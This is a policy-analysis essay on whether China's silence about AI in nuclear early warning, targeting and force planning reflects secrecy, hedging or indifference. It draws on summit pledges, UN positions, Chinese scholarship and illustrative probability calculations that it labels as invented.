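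Chinese experts disagree about how serious the threat is. Some cited by the Jamestown Foundation argue that drones with conventional warheads would do little damage to hardened silos, and that geography would make it hard for drones to hunt launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that deterrence will hold, because nuclear states protect their forces with hardening, concealment and redundancy. The Jamestown Foundation also cautions that such writings are a poor guide to what Beijing will do.

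The same fear of American surveillance could also make China want some limits. Yuan writes that Beijing has promoted agreements under which countries would not use AI-enabled weapons to attack each other's strategic assets. Such an agreement would protect Chinese launchers while leaving China free to automate its own warning system. The fear therefore explains China's silence about early warning better than its silence about targeting, where China could gain from a mutual limit.

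### Catching up, and the price of a promise

Yuan judges that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump claimed in September 2026 that America was ahead in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A country that is behind may expect any rule written now to preserve the leader's advantage, which is similar to how Beijing came to see the early proposals for a nuclear test ban.

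China plausibly wants to keep its options open on military AI in general, but this motive is weak for nuclear warning, targeting and planning. A rule requiring an officer to confirm each warning wouldn't stop a country from improving its software, and the country with the worse software would need the officer more.

Bargaining is a better explanation. If China makes a promise for nothing, it can't trade that promise later. Washington had spent months before Lima trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, so even a one-sentence pledge had some value to the United States. But the United States had little to offer in return. As Lawfare pointed out after the 2023 summit, Washington had already committed itself to human control, so it would have given up nothing new in a joint pledge.

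The two governments now have more to trade. They agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss cutting nuclear weapons and reducing the risk of their use. China could offer a rule on AI in missile warning in exchange for something like an American no-first-use pledge. But the offer has value only if Washington wants such a rule, and the United States voted in 2025 against a UN text that demanded human control over nuclear command systems.

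China's reluctance before Lima might also have had nothing to do with keeping an option. Lawfare suggests "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules for military AI, and that it often objected to the word "responsible" as politically charged. China had itself called for a "responsible attitude" to military AI the month before, so the word can't fully explain its reluctance. Rivalry may well explain it, since officials could reject a text because Americans wrote it without having any use of AI in mind that they wanted to protect.

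### A ban with five conditions

The best evidence that China is hedging comes from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person. In those talks, China supported a ban but defined the banned weapons so narrowly that almost no real weapon would qualify.

China's position on lethal autonomous weapons changed before it settled. In 2016 China supported a binding protocol like the one that bans blinding laser weapons. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that China's next paper, in April 2018, omitted that support and introduced a narrow definition of these weapons. A few days later, on 13 April, China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would still let states develop and build them. On the same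 day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the definition. It lists five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" system:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
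- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed that states consider a legal ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics". When Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality at a meeting in Geneva that July, China's delegation replied that the five must be taken together, according to Acheson (2022) in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*.

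Suppose an armed drone patrols a valley for hours and attacks whatever moves, including farm trucks. No operator watches it, and nobody can stop or recall it after takeoff. After each flight, it changes its own software in ways its designers didn't foresee. This drone meets all five conditions. If its manufacturer then adds a radio command that makes it land, it no longer meets the termination condition and falls outside the proposed ban, even if no one ever sends the command.

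The ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics, which is one of 32 possible combinations, and armies are unlikely to want a weapon they can neither aim nor stop. China described the list as open to additions, but if a weapon must meet every condition, adding a sixth would make the banned class even smaller.

Under China's scheme, a system is "acceptable" only if it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. The drone fails that test, so it is neither banned nor acceptable. China wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable systems.

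Two other paragraphs of the 2022 paper bear more directly on nuclear planning. In one, China argued that autonomy outside the "killing chain", as in reconnaissance drones, raises no humanitarian concerns. In the other, it described that chain as observation, orientation, decision and action. It argued that autonomy in some of these steps need not cause indiscriminate harm, so general restrictions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. This is the closest China has come to an official argument for leaving AI unrestricted in the work before a decision to attack. The argument was about conventional weapons, but its reasoning would apply equally to software that searches for missile launches.

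The narrow definition might still have been sincere. Kania thought the Chinese military was unlikely to release weapons it couldn't control, because its command culture prizes central control. China's diplomats may therefore have listed what its generals really feared. But the military's own 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania concluded that China had a "preference for optionality".

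China's votes are also ambiguous. In 2023 it abstained on a UN resolution that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 it abstained again when 163 states called for negotiations on rules. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a scholar at a French research institute, calling China's stance "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

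At the treaty's review conference in Geneva the next month, however, China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. Russia led the opposition. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. China's openness counts against the idea that it simply avoids commitments, but it carried little risk, since any country could block the result and Russia was already doing so.

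### Whether the Lima sentence works the same way

The Lima sentence rules out handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, which no government is known to be planning. Joe Wang, a former US official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that a pledge on nuclear command was "low-hanging fruit" and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. Like the five-condition ban, the Lima sentence requires China to give up little and does not restrict the most useful applications of AI.

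China wrote the five conditions itself and defended them when Canada challenged them, but the idea behind the Lima sentence came from Washington, where an advisory commission had proposed something very similar in 2021. China may still have bargained the Americans down to this sentence from a broader text.

The Lima pledge is also harder to evade than China's proposed ban. A manufacturer can exempt a weapon from the ban by adding a stop command, but a government that let software decide on a nuclear launch would clearly break the pledge even if the software had an off switch. A government could still argue that the pledge allows automatic retaliation that leaders switch on in advance, but the pledge would make such a system awkward to defend.

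China took at least a year to accept the Lima sentence. If it thought the pledge left every useful option open, it had little reason to wait, unless it was holding out for something in return. The sentence leaves China free in much the same way as China's definition of autonomous weapons does, but the delay makes it weaker evidence that China meant to keep its options open.

### The white paper of 2025

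A government that makes a specific promise and then returns to vague language may be trying to regain its freedom of action. In her study for SIPRI, Saalman reads the November 2025 white paper as a return to broader wording, which gives this suspicion some support. But she doesn't accuse China of renouncing the promise it made in Lima, and she sees similar fluctuations in the United States, which had not published a new review of its nuclear posture.

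The white paper may lack the Lima sentence simply because officials writing a general document reused a general formula, as they had at the UN that April. China's *Working paper* (2025), issued on the same day as the white paper, 27 November, makes this more plausible. It went to members of the conventional weapons treaty, under which China had proposed its ban on autonomous weapons. In it, China supported further talks on these weapons but didn't repeat the five conditions or the proposal for a ban. It would be rash to conclude that China had abandoned its definition that day, and the missing Lima sentence should be treated with the same caution.

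The comparison is imperfect because the working paper was a short statement about conventional arms, including landmines, while the white paper covered nuclear forces at length. That makes the omission from the white paper more surprising.

The omission is a reason for slightly more suspicion, but it is too weak to support the whole argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government backing away from Lima would leave the sentence out 95 times in 100, while one reusing stock language would leave it out 70 times in 100. A reader who put the chance of a retreat at 30 per cent before opening the white paper should then raise it to about 37 per cent.

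### A plan to protect, or a door left open

China could be staying silent to protect a capability it has planned (an active hedge), or it could have no such plan but not want to rule one out (a passive hedge).

An active hedge makes sense only if the planned capability would break the promise China is avoiding. Most military AI wouldn't, since China could adopt even the broader American wording and still use software to sort satellite pictures, merge radar data and draft strike plans. Silence would keep open a narrower option, such as carrying out a step with no person involved.

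Suppose the Rocket Force planned to let software order mobile launchers out of their garages as soon as a satellite detected an attack. This could save several minutes, but a false alarm would send nuclear launchers onto the roads, where American satellites could see them and analysts could mistake the movement for preparation to strike. The system would be consistent with the Lima sentence, because moving launchers is not a decision to use a nuclear weapon, but it would break a promise of human control over force management. Officers who wanted the system would therefore have good reason to oppose that promise, and they would probably want to keep the reason secret.

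A passive hedge needs much less. For example, a diplomat might circulate a draft sentence on AI in missile warning, and a general might ask whether anyone can be sure that China won't need full automation in 2035. Nobody could be sure, so the diplomat would delete the sentence. This would not require a hidden programme, and the officials involved may have given the question little thought.

Fear of American surveillance and the wish for faster warning are the motives most likely to produce an active hedge, because they would give China a particular use for AI. Reluctance to accept limits while catching up and the wish to save a concession for later fit a passive hedge just as well as an active one. China is known to be building the satellites and radars needed for faster warning, but there is no good public evidence that it plans to remove people from any nuclear task. A passive hedge is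 therefore more likely on present evidence, partly because it requires so few assumptions.

The motive for keeping options open is also less specific to China. Yuan writes that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for nuclear command on the assumption that the others are doing the same. A government that believes this has a reason to keep its options open even if its own officers distrust the technology.

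A passive hedge can become an active one without a decision by China's leaders. A missile unit might buy scheduling software, find that it works well in exercises and stop assigning an officer to approve each movement. If a diplomat then proposed a promise of human control, the unit would have a reason to object, because it would already be relying on the software.

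## The case that Beijing does not see a question to answer

On the indifference view, China's leaders have made no promise about using AI in nuclear warning or planning because they see no need for one. A hedge, even a passive one, would require somebody in Beijing to think the freedom to use AI this way is worth keeping, and perhaps nobody has considered the matter that closely.

Beijing may not see a question to answer for any of three reasons. Its leaders may have considered AI's role in warning, targeting and planning and judged it unimportant. They may have no position because nobody has asked them to decide. Or they may believe that the Lima sentence settled the matter, since a person will decide on nuclear use whatever the software does beforehand.

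### A country that strikes second can wait

No Chinese official is known to have argued that China's no-first-use pledge makes AI in nuclear warning irrelevant, but the argument follows easily. If leaders intend to retaliate only after a nuclear strike has landed, they don't need an AI model to estimate the likelihood of an attack, because they will know an alarm was false when no missiles arrive.

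Suppose a country has 100 missiles, of which 30 would survive a first strike. If its leaders decide to fire before impact, they can launch up to 100 instead of 30, so a faster decision gains them at most 70 missiles. Leaders who think 30 would deter anyone have little reason to want the other 70, or to accept the risks of a faster warning system. Yuan finds general confidence in deterrence among Chinese experts, which fits this reasoning.

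No first use gives Beijing a reason to think little about AI in early warning, but hardly any reason to ignore it in the tasks that follow an attack, such as force management and option generation. A country that has just absorbed a nuclear strike doesn't know which launchers still exist, which roads are open or which units can receive its orders. Its peacetime plans may assign targets to missiles that have been destroyed. Software that tracked the surviving forces and rebuilt the plans would arguably be more useful to a country that strikes second than to one that strikes first. Officers might have hours or days to do this work by hand, but with broken communications and fewer colleagues.

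### The Party's command and Washington's question

The Communist Party's control of nuclear weapons may also make the question seem odd to Chinese leaders. They reserve the launch decision for the Central Military Commission and exclude even theatre commanders from it, so they are unlikely to hand it to a program. If a foreigner asked whether AI might take over nuclear command, a Chinese leader could sincerely answer that the Party commands the missiles and consider the subject closed.

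This explains why nobody in Beijing would want a machine that launches missiles, but not why leaders would lack interest in software that advises the commission. Tight control may even make such software more attractive. When every decision goes up to a handful of people, somebody has to condense the information for them, and China Brief reports that Chinese experts worry about commanders being overwhelmed by it. Leaders who suspect their officers of reporting broken silos as ready might prefer a program that reads the sensors directly. Such a program would shape what the commission believes without taking any authority from it, so a leader concerned only with who holds authority would see no problem.

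Some Chinese writers treat the subject as an American agenda. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), in a Tsinghua University report on the global governance of AI, write that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" to build their own advantage. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority. An official who shares this view may think the danger is real but hold the United States responsible for it.

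The published literature has the same slant. Chinese analysts write at length about American and Russian military AI, but Yuan found no detailed public discussion of China's own work on AI in nuclear command. The analysts may believe that the problem is American, or they may consider it unwise to publish on Chinese nuclear software, in which case secrecy would again explain the silence.

The subject has also become harder to label as American, since Washington opposed Mexico's 2025 UN resolution on it. If Beijing had been ignoring the subject only because Americans were pushing it, the resolution was a chance to take it up, but China abstained.

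### What Chinese experts have written

Chinese scholars have treated AI's effect on nuclear risk as a real question since at least 2018, though they disagree about how large the effect is. In August of that year, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng published the Tsinghua University report that warned of less credible retaliation. In terms of the example above, they feared that fewer than 30 missiles would survive. If better reconnaissance cut the survivors to 3, speed would save 97 missiles instead of 70, and waiting would look reckless. Saalman reports that Chen and Zhu expected leaders to face more pressure to strike first, and thought an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI.

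They were alarmed, but they also argued that better reconnaissance could give more credible information to governments that distrust each other, that countries could harden their silos, and that AI could help verify disarmament.

In Saalman's summary, Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early-warning detection more reliable, reduce misjudgement and improve the performance of nuclear command systems. Yuan cites Zhang's work, along with an American article, for several dangers: less time to decide, thin or biased data that distort assessments, and rival systems whose reasoning neither side can follow. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, the quality of the information software gives leaders affects the chance of nuclear war.

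Newer work discusses the danger of deception. According to China Brief, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, described in April 2025 several ways AI in NC3 would raise the risk of escalation. Yuan cites that article and an older one for the possibility that an enemy could contaminate a model's training data, or change the look of its own mobile launchers, so that the model misidentifies what it sees. In Saalman's summary, Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, argued in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave people doubting the system's decisions in an emergency.

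This literature even discusses force management, which gets the least attention. In an article on intelligent weapons, Huang Zhong (2020) argues that AI will bring new risks and uncertainty to the daily management of nuclear weapons.

The broadest survey is *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), written for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Su and Yuan found a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some military officers, all writing unofficially, that AI should remain "auxiliary" at the strategic level and that humans should make the final decision. But one author they quote cautions that people find it hard to intervene and stop a false alarm when a machine issues the warning. Another writes that the results of such a system are often hard to verify in the real world.

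Among the dissenters, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) conclude in a study of AI's effect on the forms of war that it strengthens conventional deterrence and does not affect strategic stability based on nuclear deterrence. Their study is the best scholarly support for the idea that the matter is unimportant. Other scholars quoted by Su and Yuan reason that AI can't fundamentally change the ability of the major powers' missiles to survive an attack and get through defences. That argument concerns what an enemy's AI can do to missiles and doesn't address the risk that a country's own software misleads its leaders.

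Work published in 2026 has changed the debate only a little. Yuan reported in May that Chinese experts still expect AI to matter more for conventional than for nuclear weapons, and see no clear sign that any nuclear state intends to apply it to the weapons themselves. The risks Yuan lists are largely those in the 2023 survey, which Yuan co-wrote, although newer Chinese articles now support them. The two surveys should therefore not count as independent findings. In August, *What is nuclear order?* (Jiang 2026) listed emerging technologies among the challenges to that order.

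Some of the concern may also come from abroad. Su and Yuan trace two Chinese military analysts' list of nuclear uses for AI to a 2019 article by James Johnson in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Saalman notes that Western writing informs Chinese academic work on the subject. A scholar who summarises a foreign debate isn't necessarily reporting a worry inside the Chinese government.

### Whether scholars' worries reach the leaders

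Scholars in every country write papers that leaders don't read, and they have a professional interest in calling their subject urgent. Jiang wants Chinese and American experts to tell both governments to make AI and nuclear weapons a priority, which suggests that Jiang doesn't think Beijing already does.

Chinese research on the subject has a few visible links to the state. Zhang Gaosheng's institute belongs to the foreign ministry, and a Shanghai government programme for social science research funded a project on AI in American nuclear weapons that produced Ding and Jiang's article. So some officials thought the subject worth funding, at least where it concerns American weapons, but a city's grant committee has no say over missile warning.

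Officials' words and actions are better evidence than scholars' writing. At the 2022 Party congress, as Yuan quotes him, Xi called in a single sentence for a powerful "strategic deterrence" system and for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". He was paying attention to both halves of the subject, though he didn't connect them. In October 2025 China's delegation told the UN disarmament committee that China "attaches great importance to the huge risks" of military AI. Eight days later its diplomats abstained on Mexico's draft, which had nuclear command, control and communications in its title, so someone must have read the draft and decided how to vote.

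This makes it hard to believe that Beijing thinks the whole matter trivial. Its leaders could still care about military AI in general and, like Jia and Wang, consider the nuclear part minor, but they would be disagreeing with much of what their own experts have written.

The foreign ministry plainly knows about the question, but China's leaders may still have formed no position on it. The ministry may not have an answer from the Central Military Commission, and a government without a settled view may well abstain. Leaders also have limited time. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chinese analysts expected the two presidents to concentrate on broader political issues, such as channels for communicating about military AI risks. A rule on targeting software may therefore never have reached the agenda, rather than having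 been rejected.

The belief that Lima settled the question fits the record best. In 2023 the experts' consensus was that AI assists and a human decides, which is close to what Xi affirmed a year later. A leader who had heard this from advisers could reasonably conclude that AI that only assists needs no special rule. An influential school of Chinese scholars also sees nuclear weapons as only one factor in stability between states. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often include general topics. An official trained to think this way may consider one general sentence about human control the right level of detail.

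People outside China share this belief. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers fixate on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. Shanahan objects that the Lima consensus overshadows the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on.

A writer can even describe that problem without noticing it. Su and Yuan quote a Chinese article on an American project in which software drafts several plans and the commander picks the best "without having to care about the specific details of each plan". This is nearly the same as the case of the thousand plans, but the passage presents it as a way to relieve staff officers of calculation and save time.

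### If China stops waiting for the explosion

No first use gives Beijing reason to be indifferent to AI in nuclear warning only while it plans to wait for an attack to land before retaliating. As China's satellites and radars improve, its leaders may come to prefer an early-warning counterstrike, launched before the incoming missiles arrive. If they do, they would want the other 70 missiles. They would also need to know within minutes whether the attack was real, so the software that interprets the warning would matter a great deal. A false alarm would no longer end harmlessly, because they would launch before anyone could see that nothing had landed.

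Defenders of the indifference view can reply that even this posture may leave people time to decide. Suppose leaders have 20 minutes after the first alert and need 4 to send the order. If staff take 10 minutes to reconcile the satellite and radar data, the leaders have 6 minutes to decide. If software does the same work in 2 minutes, they have 14. Chinese experts have made this case for AI in warning, and *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025) agrees that it could help prevent escalation if people understand the risks better. Leaders with early warning can also still choose to wait if they trust their submarines and hidden launchers to survive.

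Leaders may not keep the extra minutes. SIPRI (2025) warns that decision-support software could push them to react faster and so raise the risk of error. Generals who see a clear answer after 2 minutes may expect leaders to give an order after 4 minutes.

The reply also contradicts the claim it was meant to defend. Fourteen minutes are better than six only if the software's answer is right, so somebody has to decide how to test it, how many false alarms to tolerate and who may overrule it. A government that counts on AI to give its leaders time to think can't also regard AI in early warning as unimportant.

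## Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Secrecy, hedging and indifference would each lead China to say nothing specific about AI in nuclear warning, targeting and planning, so the silence alone can't show which explanation is right. But the explanations differ on whether China is silent only about AI, whether it refuses promises that would disclose nothing, and whether its armed forces are moving towards uses of AI that such promises would forbid.

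### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the predictions with the public record up to early December 2026.

| Question | If the reason is secrecy | If China is hedging | If Beijing is indifferent | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is China silent only about AI? | No. It treats AI like other nuclear subjects, with general statements and no details | Yes. It avoids even general statements that might bind it later | Yes, because officials give the subject little thought | China makes general statements about alert levels, targeting, command and warning, but none specifically about AI in this work |
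| Does it refuse promises that disclose nothing? | Rarely | Usually, or it narrows them until they cost nothing | Rarely, if somebody senior asks | It accepted the Lima sentence after at least a year. A disputed press report says it refused broader limits in 2024 |
| Is its practice moving? | No prediction, since it would be silent either way | An active hedge predicts work on automating some nuclear tasks fully. A passive hedge predicts nothing in particular | AI arrives through ordinary purchases, with no special rule for nuclear work | China is adding warning satellites and silos, and its military is buying AI. No good public evidence shows software replacing people in a nuclear task |

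China's general statements about nuclear warning and targeting suggest that secrecy alone doesn't explain its silence on AI. But they don't show whether China is hedging or indifferent, since either could lead it to leave out an equally general statement about AI.

Signs of official attention to AI help to tell the explanations apart. A September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, notes that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In June Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield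 to a key one.

Reuters doesn't report either man mentioning missile warning or strike planning. Chen's remark is still a problem for the view that the Lima sentence settled the matter. That view depends on AI remaining an assistant, and Chen thinks it has already become more than that in conventional war.

Better evidence about Chinese practice would help most, but it is the hardest to get. A purchase order for software that sends nuclear launchers out of their garages in response to a satellite alert, without an officer's approval, would be strong evidence of an active hedge. An order for software that drafts the same movements for an officer to approve would be much weaker evidence. A training manual that required an officer to confirm every warning would be evidence against an active hedge in early warning, because China would already be doing what it had declined to promise.

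### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a reader starts by thinking the three explanations equally likely, at one third each. All the other inputs to this example are invented.

China has not endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, a broad multilateral text on military AI. A secretive government would very probably stay out, because endorsing the text invites questions about its forces. So would a hedging government, because the text might restrict it later. We estimate the chance of staying out at 0.9 for both. An indifferent government has less reason to object but might not bother to endorse the text, so we estimate its chance at 0.6.

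Multiplying each third by these chances gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 gives new probabilities of 0.375 for secrecy, 0.375 for hedging and 0.25 for indifference.

Another example again starts with a probability of one third for each explanation. An American negotiator privately proposes a sentence that discloses nothing, such as one saying that a person will confirm every warning of a nuclear attack before the warning reaches either country's leaders, and China refuses it. A secretive government would have little to protect by refusing, and an indifferent one would have little reason to argue, so each might have a 0.3 chance of refusing, compared with 0.8 for a hedging government. The same calculation then gives about 0.21 for secrecy, 0.57 for hedging and 0.21 for indifference.

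| Explanation | At the start | After China stays out of the broad text | After China refuses the private sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.21 |
| Hedge | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.57 |
| Indifference | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The private refusal is more informative because its probability differs more between the explanations. On these numbers, a hedging government is 2.7 times as likely as a secretive one to refuse the private sentence, but no more likely to stay out of the broad text. Even if China stayed out of twenty such texts, that would not help distinguish hedging from secrecy.

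If China accepted the private sentence, that would be just as informative. The probability that its silence is a hedge would fall to 0.125, and the probabilities of the other two explanations would rise to about 0.44 each.

The public record contains no clear refusal of this kind. The closest is a disputed report that China rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at the Geneva talks of May 2024. If there is an even chance that China did refuse, and otherwise nobody asked, the probability of the hedge is about 0.45. That is probably too high, because Washington reportedly wanted a broader limit, which a secretive government might refuse for other reasons. Some of the best evidence may already be in Washington, in the American negotiators' notes, which would show what they offered and how the Chinese side answered.

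#### When more than one explanation is true

Both observations are less informative if more than one explanation applies. Suppose China's diplomats are indifferent but consult a missile force that wants to keep everything secret. The chance that China stays out of a broad text might then be 0.9 instead of 0.6. That chance would be the same under all three explanations, so China's absence would not help tell them apart.

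The private refusal would also be weaker evidence. If a secretive government includes some officers who want to keep the option of full automation, its chance of refusing the sentence might be 0.6 instead of 0.3. After a refusal, the probabilities would then be 0.35 for secrecy, 0.47 for a hedge and 0.18 for indifference. A hedge would still be the most likely explanation, but by a much smaller margin. The labels would also be misleading, because the "secretive" government would be partly hedging.

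### The Brookings proposals

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which gives an American and a Chinese view of limits on military AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the American paper, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the Chinese one. Both are part of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and which, according to The Straits Times, helps inform official discussions. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

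Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack could struggle to tell whether the attack was intended. If China accepted this proposal, it would have to limit its cyber forces but could keep automating its own warning and planning.

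China would also benefit, since the rule would protect the command system of its smaller nuclear force. A secretive, hedging or indifferent government could therefore accept it, so acceptance would do little to show which of the three China is. Acceptance would, however, put AI and nuclear command in the same Chinese commitment, which would be hard to reconcile with the reported Chinese view that even discussing the subject undermines deterrence. A refusal might only mean that China wanted to keep its cyber options.

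Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. The rule on nuclear use adds little to the Lima sentence beyond naming AI. China would give up almost nothing by accepting it, whichever explanation is right. A refusal would be very surprising, and would suggest that somebody in Beijing wanted to protect an automatic retaliation system.

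Jiang's most useful test is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which he wants so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. If the definition covered nuclear operations, negotiators would have to decide whether a leader is in control when nobody has checked the warning on the screen, or when software has discarded 997 of 1,000 plans.

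A hedging government would probably push for a definition of meaningful human control that covered only the final order, much as China narrowed its proposed ban on autonomous weapons. An indifferent government would have no reason to dispute the wording. A secretive one could accept a general definition but might object to examples drawn from real warning centres. Jiang's policy brief on emerging technologies calls for more research on actual military uses of AI to establish what meaningful human control looks like in practice, but nuclear secrecy hides most of those uses. China could therefore refuse a detailed definition to protect its secrets, or a general one because it is hedging.

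Agreement on an undefined phrase would prove very little. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, both governments said they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that Washington often uses the term for reducing risks between rivals, while Beijing includes respect for its core interests, Taiwan above all. The two governments could likewise agree on "meaningful human control" but mean different things by it.

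### Eight recommendations, and what they would test

Jiang's policy brief, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, makes eight recommendations, which differ greatly in what they could reveal.

Jiang proposes that Chinese and American leaders reaffirm the principle of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. This wording is broader than the Lima sentence, since control over weapons could include moving them and putting them on alert. If China repeated only the Lima wording, that would weaken the suspicion that its 2025 white paper was a retreat. If it accepted Jiang's wording and applied it to force management, that would be evidence that it was not hedging there. If it refused to reaffirm anything, that would strengthen the suspicion of a retreat, though Beijing might also be withholding the sentence as a bargaining chip.

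China's response to Jiang's proposed promise not to attack AI systems within each other's NC3 would help distinguish secrecy from hedging. To accept, China would have to sign a text implying that its NC3 contains AI or might one day. A government that wanted secrecy would be reluctant to sign, but one that was hedging would have a reason to, because the promise would protect software it might want later. Acceptance would therefore be evidence against the secrecy explanation and consistent with hedging. It could easily be mistaken for a concession on human control, even though China wouldn't have given up any use of AI.

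He also proposes that both countries explore a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons, such as armed underwater drones. China could agree without revealing anything about its existing forces. A refusal would suggest that China wanted to keep the option of using such platforms, but because they are a way of delivering weapons, it would be weak evidence about AI in warning or planning.

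His call for "nuclear fail-safe", meaning safeguards that stop a fault or mistake from leading to a launch, could lead each country to review its own systems. China could announce such a review without publishing the results or promising to change anything, so even a hedging government could agree to one. The announcement would be modest evidence against indifference, because an indifferent government has no reason to spend its officers' time on a review.

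The other recommendations include a crisis mechanism for unmanned equipment and space assets, and training for other nuclear states. Jiang also suggests working together on popular culture about AI and nuclear weapons, which Beijing could accept whichever explanation is correct.

A promise that a person will check each missile warning, or review the strike plans that software discards, would be a better test than anything on this list or in the Brookings proposals as Reuters reports them. It would disclose almost nothing, and it would restrict exactly the uses that a hedge is supposed to protect.

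### Agreements built on public standards

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, set out a different approach in a November 2026 paper. By then, the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference had ended without an agreed document, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces had expired that February. Perry World House doubts that the old form of arms control can work among three major nuclear powers. It announced a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that could win support in Washington and especially in Beijing.

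The paper acknowledges that governments want flexibility while a technology is new, which is the motive for a passive hedge. But it argues that people overstate this obstacle, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. An agreement reached now would apply to systems that will still be developing for years. Much military AI also has commercial origins, so its testing standards are partly public, and an agreement could cite them more easily than it could cite a classified programme.

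Suppose, for example, that both governments were asked to promise to test any AI used in missile warning against a published standard for handling unfamiliar data. China would have to agree to testing, but not to share its software or results. Acceptance would show that secrecy doesn't prevent every commitment about a specific task. It would be weaker evidence about a hedge, because a fully automatic system could also pass the test. If the promise also covered systems that a country might build in future, a refusal would be hard to explain by secrecy, but Beijing might still object to a standard written by American companies.

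### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

US officials could put these proposals to China directly in the intergovernmental dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May and spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. The ministry's statement doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

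The first session took place in New York in September as part of China-US trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, neither of whom commands nuclear forces, led it. If nobody there raised missile warning, that silence would be about equally likely under all three explanations, so it shouldn't change a reader's view of any of them.

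At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. By the end of that week, both presidents had agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, the White House announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share.

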